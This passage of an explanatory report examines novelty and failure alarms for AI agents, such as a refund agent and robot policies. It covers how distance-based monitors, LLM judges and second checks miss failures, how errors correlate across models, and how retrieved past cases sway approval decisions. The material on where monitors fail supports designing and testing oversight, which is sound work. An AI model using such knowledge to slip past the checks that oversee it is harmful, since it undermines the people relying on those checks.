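| Trivial changes | Rewords a real request without changing its meaning | The alarm does not react |

The shop can get realistic novel cases at no cost by removing a whole kind of request. It has to recalculate the threshold without those cases, and it should not have used them to choose the features either. Directions that work for one kind of novelty can fail for another, as happened with the image classifiers. The shop then puts that kind back and repeats the test with another.

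The sample size for this test is the number of withheld kinds of request, so five hundred furniture returns count as one. If the alarm detects all ten withheld kinds, the true share of new kinds it would detect could still be as low as 74 percent, because an alarm with that detection rate would catch all ten about 5 percent of the time ($0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$). This estimate also assumes that future new kinds will resemble the ones the shop withheld, and a canceled concert may be stranger than any of them.

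A single average hides the difference between how well the alarm detects blatant novelty and how well it detects subtle novelty. If a test set contains 90 blatant cases (concert tickets) and 10 subtle ones (diverted refunds), an alarm that catches every blatant case but no subtle ones scores 90 percent. The shop should report each group separately, as the crane study did for different motor speeds.

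**Matched pairs.** A high detection rate can also be an illusion. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, simulated a support desk and inserted faults into correct runs. Some faults, such as a skipped step, need not change the final reply. A language model that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34 and 76 percent of runs with four such types of fault. That looks like partial success, but what the model saw was identical to the fault-free version, so it must have flagged the fault-free runs just as often. Mohammadi therefore recommends reporting

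$$\text{paired discrimination}=P(\text{flag}\mid\text{altered run})-P(\text{flag}\mid\text{its original}).$$

This model flagged none of these faults until it was told to check each step. With that instruction, it flagged all of them and raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs.

The shop can use the same method to test whether the alarm detects novelty. Suppose it takes 100 furniture returns and changes each into a request about a canceled concert. If the alarm sounds for 45 of the originals and 60 of the altered requests, the change raised the alarm rate by only 15 percentage points, so novelty doesn't explain most of the alarms.

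If a language model writes the altered request in each pair but a customer wrote the original, the alarm may only be detecting the model's writing style. The shop can avoid this by having the same model lightly reword the originals.

A request in Welsh is novel but harmless. In a test of novelty, the alarm is right to sound, but it still takes up staff time. The shop should count these alarms separately to see how much time they take. It also needs to decide before the test which changes count as novel. Otherwise it may count the alarms for a new country as successes or mistakes, depending on which makes the alarm look better.

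In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) separated novelty from harm by writing 112 unusual driving scenarios, 42 of them based on real incidents, and giving each one a right and a wrong action. For a stop sign on a billboard, the car either drives on correctly or brakes for no reason. The scene is equally strange either way, so an alarm that measures only strangeness can't tell the two actions apart. The shop could pair a correct and an incorrect decision on the same concert request, so that it doesn't mistake a novelty detector for a harm detector.

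### Comparing it with a current model

The refund agent runs on a language model, so the shop could ask that model, or a stronger one, whether a request looks unfamiliar. A precedent-based alarm is worth building only if it does better than this or costs much less. None of the tests above compares precedent distance with a leading 2026 model. AESOP was compared mainly with GPT-4, which dates from 2023, and its advantage may not hold against newer models.

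How the shop prompts the model will affect the result. Step-by-step instructions had a decisive effect at the simulated support desk. Adejumo and colleagues saw a smaller effect with an open model tested on 235 generated driving clips. When the model judged each clip in one step, it caught 54 percent of the wrong actions. It caught 77 percent when it first used a part of the clip that ended before the outcome to decide what the car should do, then compared that decision with what the car did, but false alarms rose from 7 to 12 percent. In the crane study, a small vision-language model missed 21 of 40 collisions even though its instructions described what to look for, and its results changed a lot with the wording.

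The model also needs to know what the shop has handled before. To a model trained on much of the internet, a canceled concert is perfectly familiar, so it may reasonably answer that nothing is unusual. The shop should therefore try three versions:

- The model sees only the new request.
- It also sees a summary of the kinds of request in the library.
- It also sees the five nearest past cases.

A yes-or-no answer gives a single pair of true and false positive rates. To compare it fairly with the alarm, the shop can set the alarm's threshold so that both flag the same share of ordinary requests, then see which catches more novel ones. In AESOP's driving test, for example, CLIP caught 86 percent of anomalies with a 5 percent false alarm rate, and GPT-4V caught 89 percent with a 10 percent rate. Neither is clearly better on these results because their false alarm rates differ.

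The third version may work best, because a model that can read the nearest cases may detect that none of them involves a concert, even when the distance is small. If so, the shop should keep its library and the retrieval step, and use the model to determine whether the nearest cases are really precedents.

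## Test whether distance predicts failure

To learn whether the alarm prevents mistakes, the shop has to compare precedent distances with a record of which decisions turned out wrong. Researchers have made this comparison for robots, programs that look for security flaws, and models that predict the properties of materials.

### Flawed code and its repaired twin

In *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026) report the test closest to the refund alarm. They trained classifiers to decide whether a function written in C or C++ contains a security flaw. Their data consist of 8,065 matched pairs, each with a flawed function and its repaired version. The two versions often differ by only a few characters, such as an added check on input length, so recognizing the project or the programmer's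 style doesn't help.

They kept 845 pairs for testing and divided them into five groups. Two groups are familiar. One is a random sample, and the other has pairs whose flaw type and repair type both occur in the training data. The remaining three are novel. One has new types of repair for known types of flaw, one comes from projects the classifiers never saw, and one has flaws that became public in 2024, after those in the training data.

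The distance is one minus the cosine similarity to the single nearest training function, which is exactly the precedent distance of the refund alarm. The embeddings come from the third layer of CodeBERT, a small language model for code, and the researchers whitened them first. With this setup, the AUROC for novelty was 0.739. That was the best result from a large grid of layers, model versions and numbers of neighbors. The average for whitened nearest-neighbor distances was 0.613, and a designer who has no novel examples to tune on should expect something closer to that. (Whitening helped a little here, since the best result without it was 0.710. With image networks it did harm.)

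To measure failure, they used a version of CodeBERT trained to find flaws, which classified 61.4 percent of the test functions correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They sorted the functions by distance into ten equal bands. Accuracy was 83.4 percent in the nearest band and 47.9 percent in the farthest, but distance predicted individual errors only weakly. The AUROC for errors, the chance that a misclassified function lies farther out than a correctly classified one, was 0.593.

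They also used CodeBERT distances to predict the errors of a second model, the 7-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5-Coder. Its accuracy fell from 68.0 percent in the nearest band to 53.9 percent in the farthest, and the AUROC for errors was 0.556. This result is more relevant to the shop, which would probably also use one model to measure distances and another to make decisions.

Qwen's average confidence in its answers hardly changed with distance, going from about 0.81 to 0.78. So distance carries some information that average confidence doesn't reflect. But distance may not rank errors better than confidence does, since confidence could still be lower for wrong answers within each band.

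### How a steep trend can give a weak ranking

The table shows what the results for the first model amount to for 1,000 functions. The middle row follows from the overall accuracy.

| Distance from the training code | Functions | Classified correctly | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest three tenths | 300 | 215 | 85 |
| Middle three tenths | 300 | 186 | 114 |
| Farthest four tenths | 400 | 214 | 186 |

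If we pick one misclassified and one correctly classified function at random, the misclassified one is in a farther row 42 percent of the time, in the same row 33 percent and in a nearer row 25 percent. Counting a tie as half gives an AUROC of about 0.59, which matches the published figure. The steep trend and the weak ranking are consistent because the error rate is much higher far from the training code, but many functions there are still classified correctly and many errors occur close by.

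There is a simple formula for the case where the error rate rises steadily with distance. If $p$ is the average error rate and $s$ is the total rise from the nearest case to the farthest, then

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac12+\frac{s}{12\,p(1-p)}.$$

The AUROC is 0.62 when the error rate averages 38.6 percent and rises by 35.5 percentage points with distance. Even if the error rate rose steadily from 0 to 100 percent, the AUROC would be only 0.83.

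The real figure is below 0.62 because the rise wasn't steady. The published numbers imply an accuracy of about 66 percent in the second and third bands, so half of the total drop came right after the nearest band. Some functions in the nearest band may be near-copies of training code, since the researchers removed only exact duplicates.

The matched pairs also explain some of the weakness. Based on the share of pairs in which both versions were classified correctly, the classifier gave both versions the same verdict in roughly 64 percent of pairs. In each of those pairs, one verdict is right and the other wrong, but the two functions are presumably almost the same distance from the training code, so no distance threshold can separate them. The shop has the same problem with the diverted refund and the honest shoe return it imitates.

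If a team handed the farthest 40 percent of functions to a person, the classifier would still make 199 of the 385 errors in the table.

### Far but right, near but wrong

Among the three novel groups, greater distance from the training code did not always mean lower accuracy. The later flaws were farthest from the training code, at an average distance of 0.705, compared with about 0.65 for code from unseen projects. Yet the classifier classified 57.4 percent of the later code correctly and only 51.7 percent of the code from unseen projects.

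The classifier also made different kinds of errors. In unseen projects, it called 50.7 percent of the repaired functions flawed. In later code, it missed 45.5 percent of the real flaws. A security team would need extra reviewers for the false alarms in the first case and extra searches for missed flaws in the second, and it couldn't tell from the distance alone which of these it needed.

Ievtushenko and colleagues conclude that high distance is "a necessary but not sufficient condition for severe degradation." The comparison of groups supports their claim that high distance is not sufficient, but their own results for each type of flaw contradict the claim that it is necessary.

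| Type of flaw | Average distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds write | 0.546 | 72.2% |
| Buffer copy without a size check | 0.595 | 67.1% |
| Out-of-bounds read | 0.557 | 66.9% |
| Null pointer dereference | 0.659 | 60.0% |
| General memory-buffer errors | 0.566 | 59.6% |
| Double free | 0.655 | 55.7% |
| Use after free | 0.566 | 54.2% |

Use after free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, has the lowest accuracy in the table, close to that of guessing. But its average distance is moderate, well below that of any of the three novel groups. Null pointer errors have the largest average distance, yet the classifier does somewhat better on them. The classifier had 1,636 training examples of use after free, so a shortage of precedents isn't the obvious explanation. Ievtushenko and colleagues suggest that this flaw depends on when the program releases and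 reuses memory, which is hard to see in a short piece of code.

Most of the errors on use-after-free flaws may have been on the more distant examples, which an average would hide. Checking this would require comparing error rates by distance within each type of flaw. Still, if errors can be this common in a whole class of flaws at a moderate average distance, a short distance is a poor reason to trust an answer.

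They also tested whether the kind of training code nearby matters. The classifier wrongly called 9.4 percent of the repaired functions farthest from flawed training code flawed, compared with 58.8 percent of those closest to it. The best version of this measure had an AUROC of 0.636.

This looks better than plain distance, but a team could not use it as easily. The test included only functions known to be repaired. A classifier trained to call code flawed when it resembles flawed examples will do so more often near those examples, and it will often be right. A team needs to know which of the classifier's warnings are false, but truly flawed functions will also tend to lie close to flawed training code.

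### Robots that fail their task

Failure is usually easy to define for a robot. For example, a robot folding a towel fails if the towel isn't folded when time runs out. Xu and colleagues built FAIL-Detect, a monitor that learns only from successful runs. At each step, it reduces the robot's observations, and in some versions its planned actions, to a single score, and sounds an alarm if the score is too high for that point in the run.

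They compared nine scores. One is a distance baseline that compresses the camera features from successful demonstrations, sorts them into 64 clusters and measures how far the current view is from the nearest cluster center. This measures distance from precedent, but uses 64 cluster centers instead of the individual past cases.

The simulated tests covered four tasks, such as hanging a tool on a frame, both under normal conditions and with a camera that moved up 10 centimeters partway through the run. Two measures of accuracy brought the total to 16 comparisons. The distance baseline ranked among the top three scores in only 3 of them and never came first, while the strongest score ranked in the top three in 11. The baseline did better on real robots, where it ranked in the top three in 7 of 12 comparisons.

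The strongest score also measures unfamiliarity. It uses a network trained to turn ordinary observations into random noise of a typical size, so an observation that produces noise of an unusual size must be unfamiliar. The baseline's poor results in simulation are therefore evidence against measuring unfamiliarity with cluster distances, but they don't show that unfamiliarity is useless for predicting failure.

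When the towel or its surroundings changed, many of the successful runs that set off false alarms were slow or jerky. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of these should perhaps count as failures. That may be reasonable, but redefining failure after seeing the alarms can make almost any alarm look good.

### What a perfect novelty alarm would have scored

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) tests the same distance baseline on five other tasks and compares it with the paper's own monitor, FIPER. It also reports the robots' success rates under normal and changed conditions. From these rates we can calculate how well a perfect novelty alarm, one that sounds in every changed run and in no normal one, would have predicted failure. For each alarm, the table gives the share of failed runs it catches, then the share of successful runs it interrupts.

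| Task | Perfect novelty alarm | Distance baseline | FIPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks (simulated) | 92% / 66% | 93% / 80% | 75% / 43% |
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 83% / 64% | 100% / 49% | 84% / 38% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block (simulated) | 54% / 42% | 100% / 83% | 98% / 56% |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel (real) | 100% / 100% | 100% / 70% | 100% / 30% |
| Pushing a chair under a table (real) | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 7% |

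A perfect novelty alarm would have been a poor predictor of failure in all five tasks. In the simulated tasks, it would have interrupted 42 to 66 percent of the successful runs, because the robots often succeeded with blocks of a new size or a target in a new place. Both real tasks were tested only under changed conditions, so the alarm would have stopped every run. The distance baseline also stopped every run in the chair task.

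On average, the baseline caught 99 percent of failures but interrupted 76 percent of successes, partly because of how it was tuned. Römer and colleagues gave each method the settings that scored best on a measure that rewards early alarms, and the baseline's best settings made it raise an alarm almost immediately. A stricter threshold would have interrupted fewer successes but missed more failures. The real tasks had only 20 test runs each.

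In the stacking task, the baseline did clearly better than a perfect novelty alarm could, probably because it measures distance throughout the run. When a robot drops a block, it soon enters situations that never occur in successful runs, and the distance grows because the run has already gone wrong. An agent that pays a refund to the wrong account gets the same confirmation message as after a correct payment, so this effect would help the shop much less.

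Run length can mislead in a similar way. One method Xu and colleagues tested usually raised an alarm only after a successful run would have ended. Römer and colleagues found that a score summed over the whole run mainly identifies failures by their length, because a robot that has failed keeps trying until time runs out.

### Requiring two signs of trouble

FIPER raises an alarm only if the robot's view is unfamiliar *and* its choice of action is uncertain. It measures unfamiliarity with two networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second is trained to match the first one's output on successful runs. The match is worse for unfamiliar views, so the difference between the two outputs serves as a novelty score.

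To measure uncertainty, FIPER has the robot's control model generate 30 to 256 plans for the same moment and calculates how scattered they are. It uses entropy instead of variance because variance is large when half the plans go left around an obstacle and half go right, even though either route is fine. Entropy stays fairly low as long as the plans form a few tight groups.

Römer and colleagues add up each score over the most recent steps and set its threshold using 50 successful runs in simulation or 10 on a real robot. The results, averaged over the five tasks, show what each part contributes.

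| Alarm | Failures caught | Successful runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar view | 89% | 55% |
| Uncertain action | 92% | 44% |
| Both together (FIPER) | 92% | 35% |

Uncertainty alone predicted failure better than novelty alone. Adding novelty to uncertainty reduced interruptions from 44 to 35 percent without missing more failures. Interrupting whenever either signal crossed the same type of threshold caught every failure but also interrupted 95 percent of successes.

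An interruption rate of 35 percent is still high, especially since the thresholds were meant to allow between 1 and 10 percent. Most test runs took place under changed conditions, and the type of threshold that worked best for FIPER has no guarantee anyway.

The shop could copy the idea by asking its agent to decide an unfamiliar request five times and stopping if the answers differ. This would help with requests that the agent gets right on only some attempts, but not with those it consistently gets wrong. Requiring both unfamiliarity and differing answers would also let through every familiar request, including the diverted refund, however uncertain the agent was.

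### Distance against a detector that learns from failures

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* tests a nearest-neighbor baseline that has a better chance of predicting failure because it can use past failures. The robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. At each step, the baseline measures the average cosine distance from the model's internal state to its nearest neighbors in successful runs, then subtracts the average distance to its nearest neighbors in failed runs. A high score means the state is far closer to past failures than to past successes, much like the shop's alarm with a separate index of failures.

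The paper's proposed monitor learns from the same runs and needs only a label for whether each one succeeded. Training requires the highest suspicion score in a failed run to exceed the highest in a successful one. It also requires scores in a failed run to be higher after their sharpest jump than before it. The table gives the balanced accuracy over failed and successful runs, where guessing would score 50 percent.

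| Robot model and tasks | Distance, familiar tasks | Distance, unseen tasks | Learned monitor, familiar tasks | Learned monitor, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | 76% | 64% | 85% | 83% |
| π0, simulated | 58% | 62% | 89% | 89% |
| π0.5, simulated | 54% | 70% | 86% | 71% |
| π0.5, real robot with cubes | 67% | 66% | 97% | 91% |
| π0.5, real robot in a kitchen setting | 69% | 64% | 97% | 97% |

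In every row, distance predicted failure better than guessing but worse than the learned monitor, usually by a wide margin. The only close result was on unseen tasks with π0.5 in simulation, where the gap between distance and the monitor is well within the variation between repeated experiments.

For π0 on familiar tasks, we can estimate the false alarm rate from a second accuracy figure that weights successes and failures by how common they are. About 84 percent of π0's runs succeeded, so the distance baseline must have interrupted only around 4 percent of successful runs while missing roughly four in five failures. By the same calculation, the learned monitor interrupted about 5 percent of successful runs and caught more than 80 percent of failures.

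Both methods used the same internal states, so the information needed to predict failure was available, but distance captured little of it. We would expect this if most of the features are irrelevant to whether the robot will fail. The learned monitor could learn which ones matter because it was trained on labeled failures. If the shop has a few hundred confirmed mistakes, it is probably better to train a small classifier on them than to store them for distance comparisons.

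### A check from materials science

Predicting the properties of materials is a useful check because the models output numbers instead of choosing among classes or actions. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) trained four types of neural network to predict properties such as stiffness. It withheld one group of materials at a time, such as carbides or cubic crystals, and applied 15 novelty detectors to the networks' embeddings. The tests covered 264 combinations of network, property and withheld group.

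All 15 detectors performed close to chance. The best was the cosine distance to the nearest training material, with an average AUROC for novelty of 0.531. Two additional classifiers, trained on labeled examples of both familiar and withheld materials, averaged only about 0.54, so in most combinations the embeddings evidently contained little that identified the withheld group. Some of these groups may not be very novel to the network, since a cubic crystal can have much the same chemistry as a crystal of another shape.

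The networks' error was larger for the withheld materials than for familiar ones in 153 of the 264 combinations. In the other 111, a perfect novelty alarm would have stopped predictions that were, on average, no worse than usual. Among the 153, distance detectors tended to identify the withheld materials better when the increase in error was larger.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the detectors could predict large errors. They discarded the predictions that each detector found most suspicious and measured how much the remaining ones improved. On a scale where discarding at random scores 0 and discarding the worst predictions first scores 1, the detectors averaged between 0.14 and 0.37. Detectors that could barely recognize novel materials still had some value for predicting failure, so the shop needs to measure both abilities.

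### Language-model agents

There is less evidence for language-model agents, and most studies of their failures use signals other than distance to a past case. As with the robots, a monitor that learned from past failures (PrefixGuard) did much better than one whose threshold came from healthy runs alone (Dubey's), although the two were tested on different benchmarks.

Distance probably predicts failure less well for these agents than for robots. A robot's control model learned its task from a limited set of demonstrations and has little other knowledge to use in situations they don't cover, whereas most of a language model's ability comes from outside the shop's library. The library does matter for the shop's own policies and habits, which the model could not have learned elsewhere, so distance may predict mistakes about those better than mistakes in general.

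### A protocol for the shop

The shop can run its own test with a few weeks of requests and some staff time.

1. **Define failure first.** Staff write down what counts as a wrong decision before anyone looks at the distances. They then judge requests without seeing the distance or whether the alarm sounded.
2. **Record the distance before the agent acts.** A distance measured after the payment may reflect the mistake itself, and it comes too late to prevent it.
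3. **Check requests at every distance.** If staff examine only the requests that set off the alarm, every mistake they find will be far from precedent, and the alarm will look perfect. They can check a larger share of the distant requests to find more mistakes, as long as they weight the results to match the normal mix.
4. **Plot the error rate by distance band.** This shows whether distance matters at all and where the risk begins to rise.
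5. **Calculate the AUROC for errors.** The shop should do the same for other signals on the same requests, such as the agent's stated confidence, disagreement between repeated attempts and the size of the refund.
6. **Count the failures that had close precedents.** These are the mistakes that a distance alarm can't catch at any tolerable threshold.

Suppose staff check 1,000 randomly chosen requests and find 40 wrong decisions.

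| Distance band | Requests | Wrong decisions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest fifth | 200 | 5 | 2.5% |
| Second fifth | 200 | 5 | 2.5% |
| Third fifth | 200 | 6 | 3% |
| Fourth fifth | 200 | 8 | 4% |
| Farthest fifth | 200 | 16 | 8% |

The error rate in the farthest fifth is more than three times that in the nearest, but the AUROC is only about 0.63. With 40 failures, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.54 to 0.72. If staff reviewed the whole farthest fifth, they would catch 16 of the 40 failures and also review 184 correct decisions. Another 16 failures are in the nearest three fifths, and the alarm would have to stop most ordinary requests to catch them.

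The shop should repeat the calculation within each kind of request. If furniture returns are both farther from precedent and harder to decide than shoe returns, distance will seem to predict failure even if it is unrelated to mistakes within either kind. In that case, a rule that sends all furniture returns to staff would work as well. The shop should also check whether distance adds anything to the best other signal, by comparing near and far requests about which the agent was equally confident.

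Staff should read every failure that had a close precedent to find out what needs fixing. The shop may need to correct a mistaken past case or withdraw an outdated one. If the alarm didn't account for a field, the shop may need to add a written rule or a separate distance for that field.

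## Decide what to do when the alarm sounds

Even a good alarm only identifies requests that might go wrong. Stopping all of them would take staff time and delay many customers who are owed a refund, so the shop has to weigh these drawbacks against the harm that stopping a request might prevent.

### The cost rule

Let $p$ be the probability that the agent's action would do harm, $H$ the cost of that harm and $S$ the cost of stopping. The agent should stop when

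$$pH>S,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p>\frac{S}{H}.$$

This is Chow's rule. *Odds Law* (2026) states it equivalently as acting only if the probability of being correct exceeds $1-S/H$.

In the earlier example of an agent's steps, 1.9 percent of alarms were real. Suppose every real alarm would have ended in harm and no false one would. Stopping is then worthwhile when the harm would cost more than about 53 times as much as a stop. If a stop takes $2 of staff time, the break-even point is about $106, so the agent should pay a $60 refund for shoes despite the alarm but hold a $150 refund for a concert ticket.

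The rule requires the probability of *harm*, which can be much lower than the share of alarms that are for novel requests. In the earlier batch of 1,000 refund requests, 40 of the 135 alarms were for novel requests, but only 11 were for harmful ones, so $p$ is about 8 percent and the break-even is about $25. Of the 865 requests that raised no alarm, 29 were harmful, so $p$ is 3.4 percent and the break-even is about $60.

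So in that batch, the alarm should change the shop's decision only for refunds between $25 and $60. Below $25, a check costs more than it saves even when the alarm sounds. Above $60, staff should check every request, even if the alarm doesn't sound. An alarm that predicted harm better would change the decision over a wider range of amounts.

The same reasoning applies to very costly actions. If an agent could delete a customer database worth $100,000, a $2 check would be worthwhile whenever the chance of harm exceeded 0.002 percent. No realistic alarm is accurate enough to rule out a risk that small, so the agent should always ask before deleting it.

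These figures also assume that staff catch every mistake. If they miss a share $\varepsilon$ of the harmful requests, stopping is worthwhile only when $p(1-\varepsilon)H>S$. If they miss one in five, harm has to cost about 66 times as much as a stop, up from 53. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) includes the cost of review and the reviewers' error rate in its break-even calculation. The shop therefore needs to measure how well staff handle the requests they get. *READY or Not* (2026) points out that the share of cases a system hands over does not measure what happens to them afterward.

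### What a second check adds

A second check that needs few resources can dismiss many false alarms before they reach a person. The language model that Sinha and colleagues used passed on 89 percent of dangerous anomalies and 10 percent of harmless ones. At those rates, a second check on the 5,090 alarms in the earlier example would pass on about 85 of the 95 real ones and 500 of the 4,995 false ones, so about 14 percent of the remaining alarms would be real. Stopping would then be worthwhile if the harm were more than about seven times as bad as a stop.

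At one cent per check, the second check costs $51 and saves about $9,000 in staff time. But it lets through 10 or 11 harmful actions that the alarm had caught. If each of these actions costs more than about $850, sending every alarm straight to staff is cheaper.

The 14 percent figure holds only if the second check's errors are independent of the alarm's, which is doubtful. The alarm passes on the strangest of the ordinary requests, and these may look strange to a language model too. If both checks read the same record, a missing or wrong field will cause errors in both. The 10 percent rate comes from harmless anomalies in made-up air-taxi scenes, so the rate for refund requests could be higher or lower.

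Errors are certainly correlated between language models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ between the errors of any two models, $k$ models are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so nine models were worth about 2.2 votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be wrong together.

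If the false alarms of the shop's two checks were correlated that strongly, the second check would let through 61 percent of the first one's false alarms instead of 10 percent. Only 2.7 percent of the remaining alarms would be real, hardly better than the original 1.9 percent. A distance calculation and a language model work very differently, so the true correlation is probably lower. The shop can measure the correlation by running the second check on a sample of its alarms and comparing the results with staff decisions.

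Using a different model for the second check may help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by a Claude model. Two reviews by that model in fresh sessions found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 percent. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. A cheaper model from another developer did no better than the Claude model. The study was small, and Song excluded one set of reviews because their origin was uncertain.

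### Other ways to respond

The agent doesn't have to choose between paying and handing the request to a person.

| Response | Example | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed with limits | Approve the refund but delay the payment for a week | A short wait for the customer | Helps only if someone notices the mistake in time |
| Run a second check | Ask another model whether the refund looks harmful | About a cent | May repeat the alarm's errors |
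| Gather information | Ask the concert promoter whether it has already repaid the customer | A message and some delay | Somebody has to know what to ask |
| Ask a person | Send the request to staff with the order record | About $2 | Staff can miss mistakes, especially among many false alarms |
| Use a safe fallback | Leave the order unchanged and tell the customer that a decision is pending | A longer wait | Delay can also do harm |

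Limits reduce how much harm an action can do, while a second check or more information changes the estimated probability of harm. Information is the best value when a single fact would settle the matter. Suppose one ticket refund in five would be a double payment of $150. Paying without a check then costs an average of $30 per request. Staff review costs an average of $8, with $2 for staff time and $6 for the one in five double payments that staff miss. Messaging the promoter costs 50 cents and would prevent every double payment if the promoter always answered correctly.

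Which fallback is safe depends on the task. A refund can usually wait, but a drone can't hover indefinitely. AESOP's guarantee that the drone will reach the chosen landing site holds only if the second check finishes within a set time. The shop also needs a time limit, after which any request still on hold goes to a person.

### Asking an expert for an analogy

When the agent asks a person, it could ask which past case the new one resembles instead of asking for a decision. *Adapting by Analogy* (Gupta, Admoni and Bajcsy, 2025) tried this with a robot arm. The robot had learned to sweep paper and candy to different places and to drop pens and markers into a mug. The researchers then gave it objects it had never seen, such as tortilla chips and a battery.

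When no training scene is similar enough to the robot's camera view, the robot asks an expert how the new scene corresponds to known ones. The expert might answer "match pencils with pens." Software then searches for training scenes in which the arm was in a similar position and a pen was where the pencil is now. If those scenes lead to different movements, the robot asks the expert to refine the answer. Once the movements mostly agree, the robot averages the embeddings of the best matches and gives the result to its control model in place of the real view, so the model acts as if the pencil were a pen.

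This raised the success rate with new objects by 76 percentage points on both tasks compared with the control model alone. Choosing training scenes by embedding similarity, without an expert, worked much less well, succeeding in about a third of the sweeping runs and none of the mug runs. The most similar scene was often not the most useful one, as Smyth and Keane found with their steel mill software.

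The expert had to answer a lot of questions, though. The robot asked for help about five times per run with tortilla chips and almost four times with crumpled paper, which it had seen in training. Gupta and colleagues call this infrequent because a sweeping run has about 80 steps. But a person answering four or five questions per run might find it quicker to do the sweeping themselves.

The method also works only if some known behavior suits the new object, and the robot can't yet recognize when none does. In the shop, if staff said to treat a canceled concert like a returned pair of shoes, the agent would refund customers whom the promoter had already repaid. The shop should therefore also ask staff how the new case *differs* from the old one, and let them answer that no past case fits.

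### How past cases sway a decision

The alarm has already retrieved the nearest past cases, so it seems natural to show them to the model that decides. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this most directly in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, a study of refund, warranty and claim requests. They paraphrased nine public policies, including those of Airbnb, eBay and Best Buy, and wrote 310 requests. They kept 65 close calls, which the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved in some attempts and denied in others.

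For each request, the researchers wrote three near-copies of it whose facts called for approval and three whose facts called for denial. The model saw the policy, the request and one of these sets of three, presented as past cases. The researchers could change the recorded decisions while keeping the facts the same, or change the facts and leave out the decisions. The table gives the share of requests that DeepSeek approved.

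| Decision recorded for the three past cases | Their facts call for approval | Their facts call for denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| None shown | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| Deny | 6.4% | 32.1% |

Without past cases, DeepSeek approved 51.5 percent. Changing only the recorded decisions from deny to approve raised approvals by 39.1 percentage points, averaged over the two columns. In one example, an Airbnb guest complained that the hot water ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek approved the refund in three of six attempts without past cases. It approved none when shown three deniable cases labeled "deny," and all six when the same cases were labeled "approve."

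The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When DeepSeek saw them without the decisions, it approved fewer requests if the past cases deserved approval. The contrast may have made requests seem weaker, as ten minutes of hot water seems a minor problem beside a stay with no water at all. Or the model may have inferred from the stronger cases what the request lacked. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

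Yao and colleagues repeated the test on six other models. They also used a second set of near-copies, which differed from the request only on the rule that made it a close call. The table gives the change in approval rate in percentage points. An asterisk means the 95 percent interval includes zero.

| Model | Decisions changed to "approve" | Same, second set | Facts changed to favor approval | Same, second set |
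|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | +51.9 | −23.8 | −12.1* |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | +31.3 | −22.1 | −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | +23.1 | −27.2 | −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4* | −3.6* | −19.0 | −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | +36.4 | −19.5 | −30.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8* | +2.3* | −12.8 | −25.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1* | −7.9 | −27.2 | −41.0 |

The largest Claude and GPT models, Opus and Sol, did not follow the recorded decisions, and Sol moved slightly away from them with the second set. But the facts of the past cases moved all six Claude and GPT models in the opposite direction from the one they supported, so removing the decisions from the records doesn't make past cases neutral.

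Telling the model not to rely on the decisions doesn't fully work either. It reduced the effect on DeepSeek from 39.0 to 29.1 points. Warning the model that some of the decisions might be wrong reduced the effect to 21.8 points.

Past decisions have the most influence when the precedent distance is small, which is when the alarm does not sound. When DeepSeek saw near-copies of a *different* request under the same policy, changing the recorded decisions had an effect of only 6.3 points, which could be chance. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found a similar pattern in agents that store their own work. The more closely a retrieved task resembled the current one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the old output, including any mistakes. An agent that answered questions about health records was right 39 percent of the time when it stored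 only correct answers, and 13 percent when it stored everything. Most of those tests used GPT-4o-mini, a weak model by current standards.

In another test by Yao and colleagues, a keyword search chose the cases from a store of 780. Reversing every stored decision moved DeepSeek's approvals 24.9 points toward the wrong decisions. The shift was still 15.6 points when the store held no near-copies of the request, so retrieving less similar cases only reduces the problem. This is another reason to check stored outcomes, at least for models that follow them.

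Even past cases with correct decisions made the strongest models perform worse. Three people independently judged 40 of the requests using only the policy, then agreed on an answer for each. Sol matched their answers 94.9 percent of the time without past cases. When the search supplied correctly decided cases, agreement fell by 15.4 percentage points for Sol and 19.7 for Opus.

These results may exaggerate what would happen in a real shop. The requests were all close calls, where a model is easiest to sway, and the researchers wrote the near-copies for the experiment. The policy didn't clearly settle the answer for most of the 40 requests, so disagreeing with the three people isn't always a mistake. The study doesn't show how often past cases would change decisions on ordinary requests.

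### When past cases help

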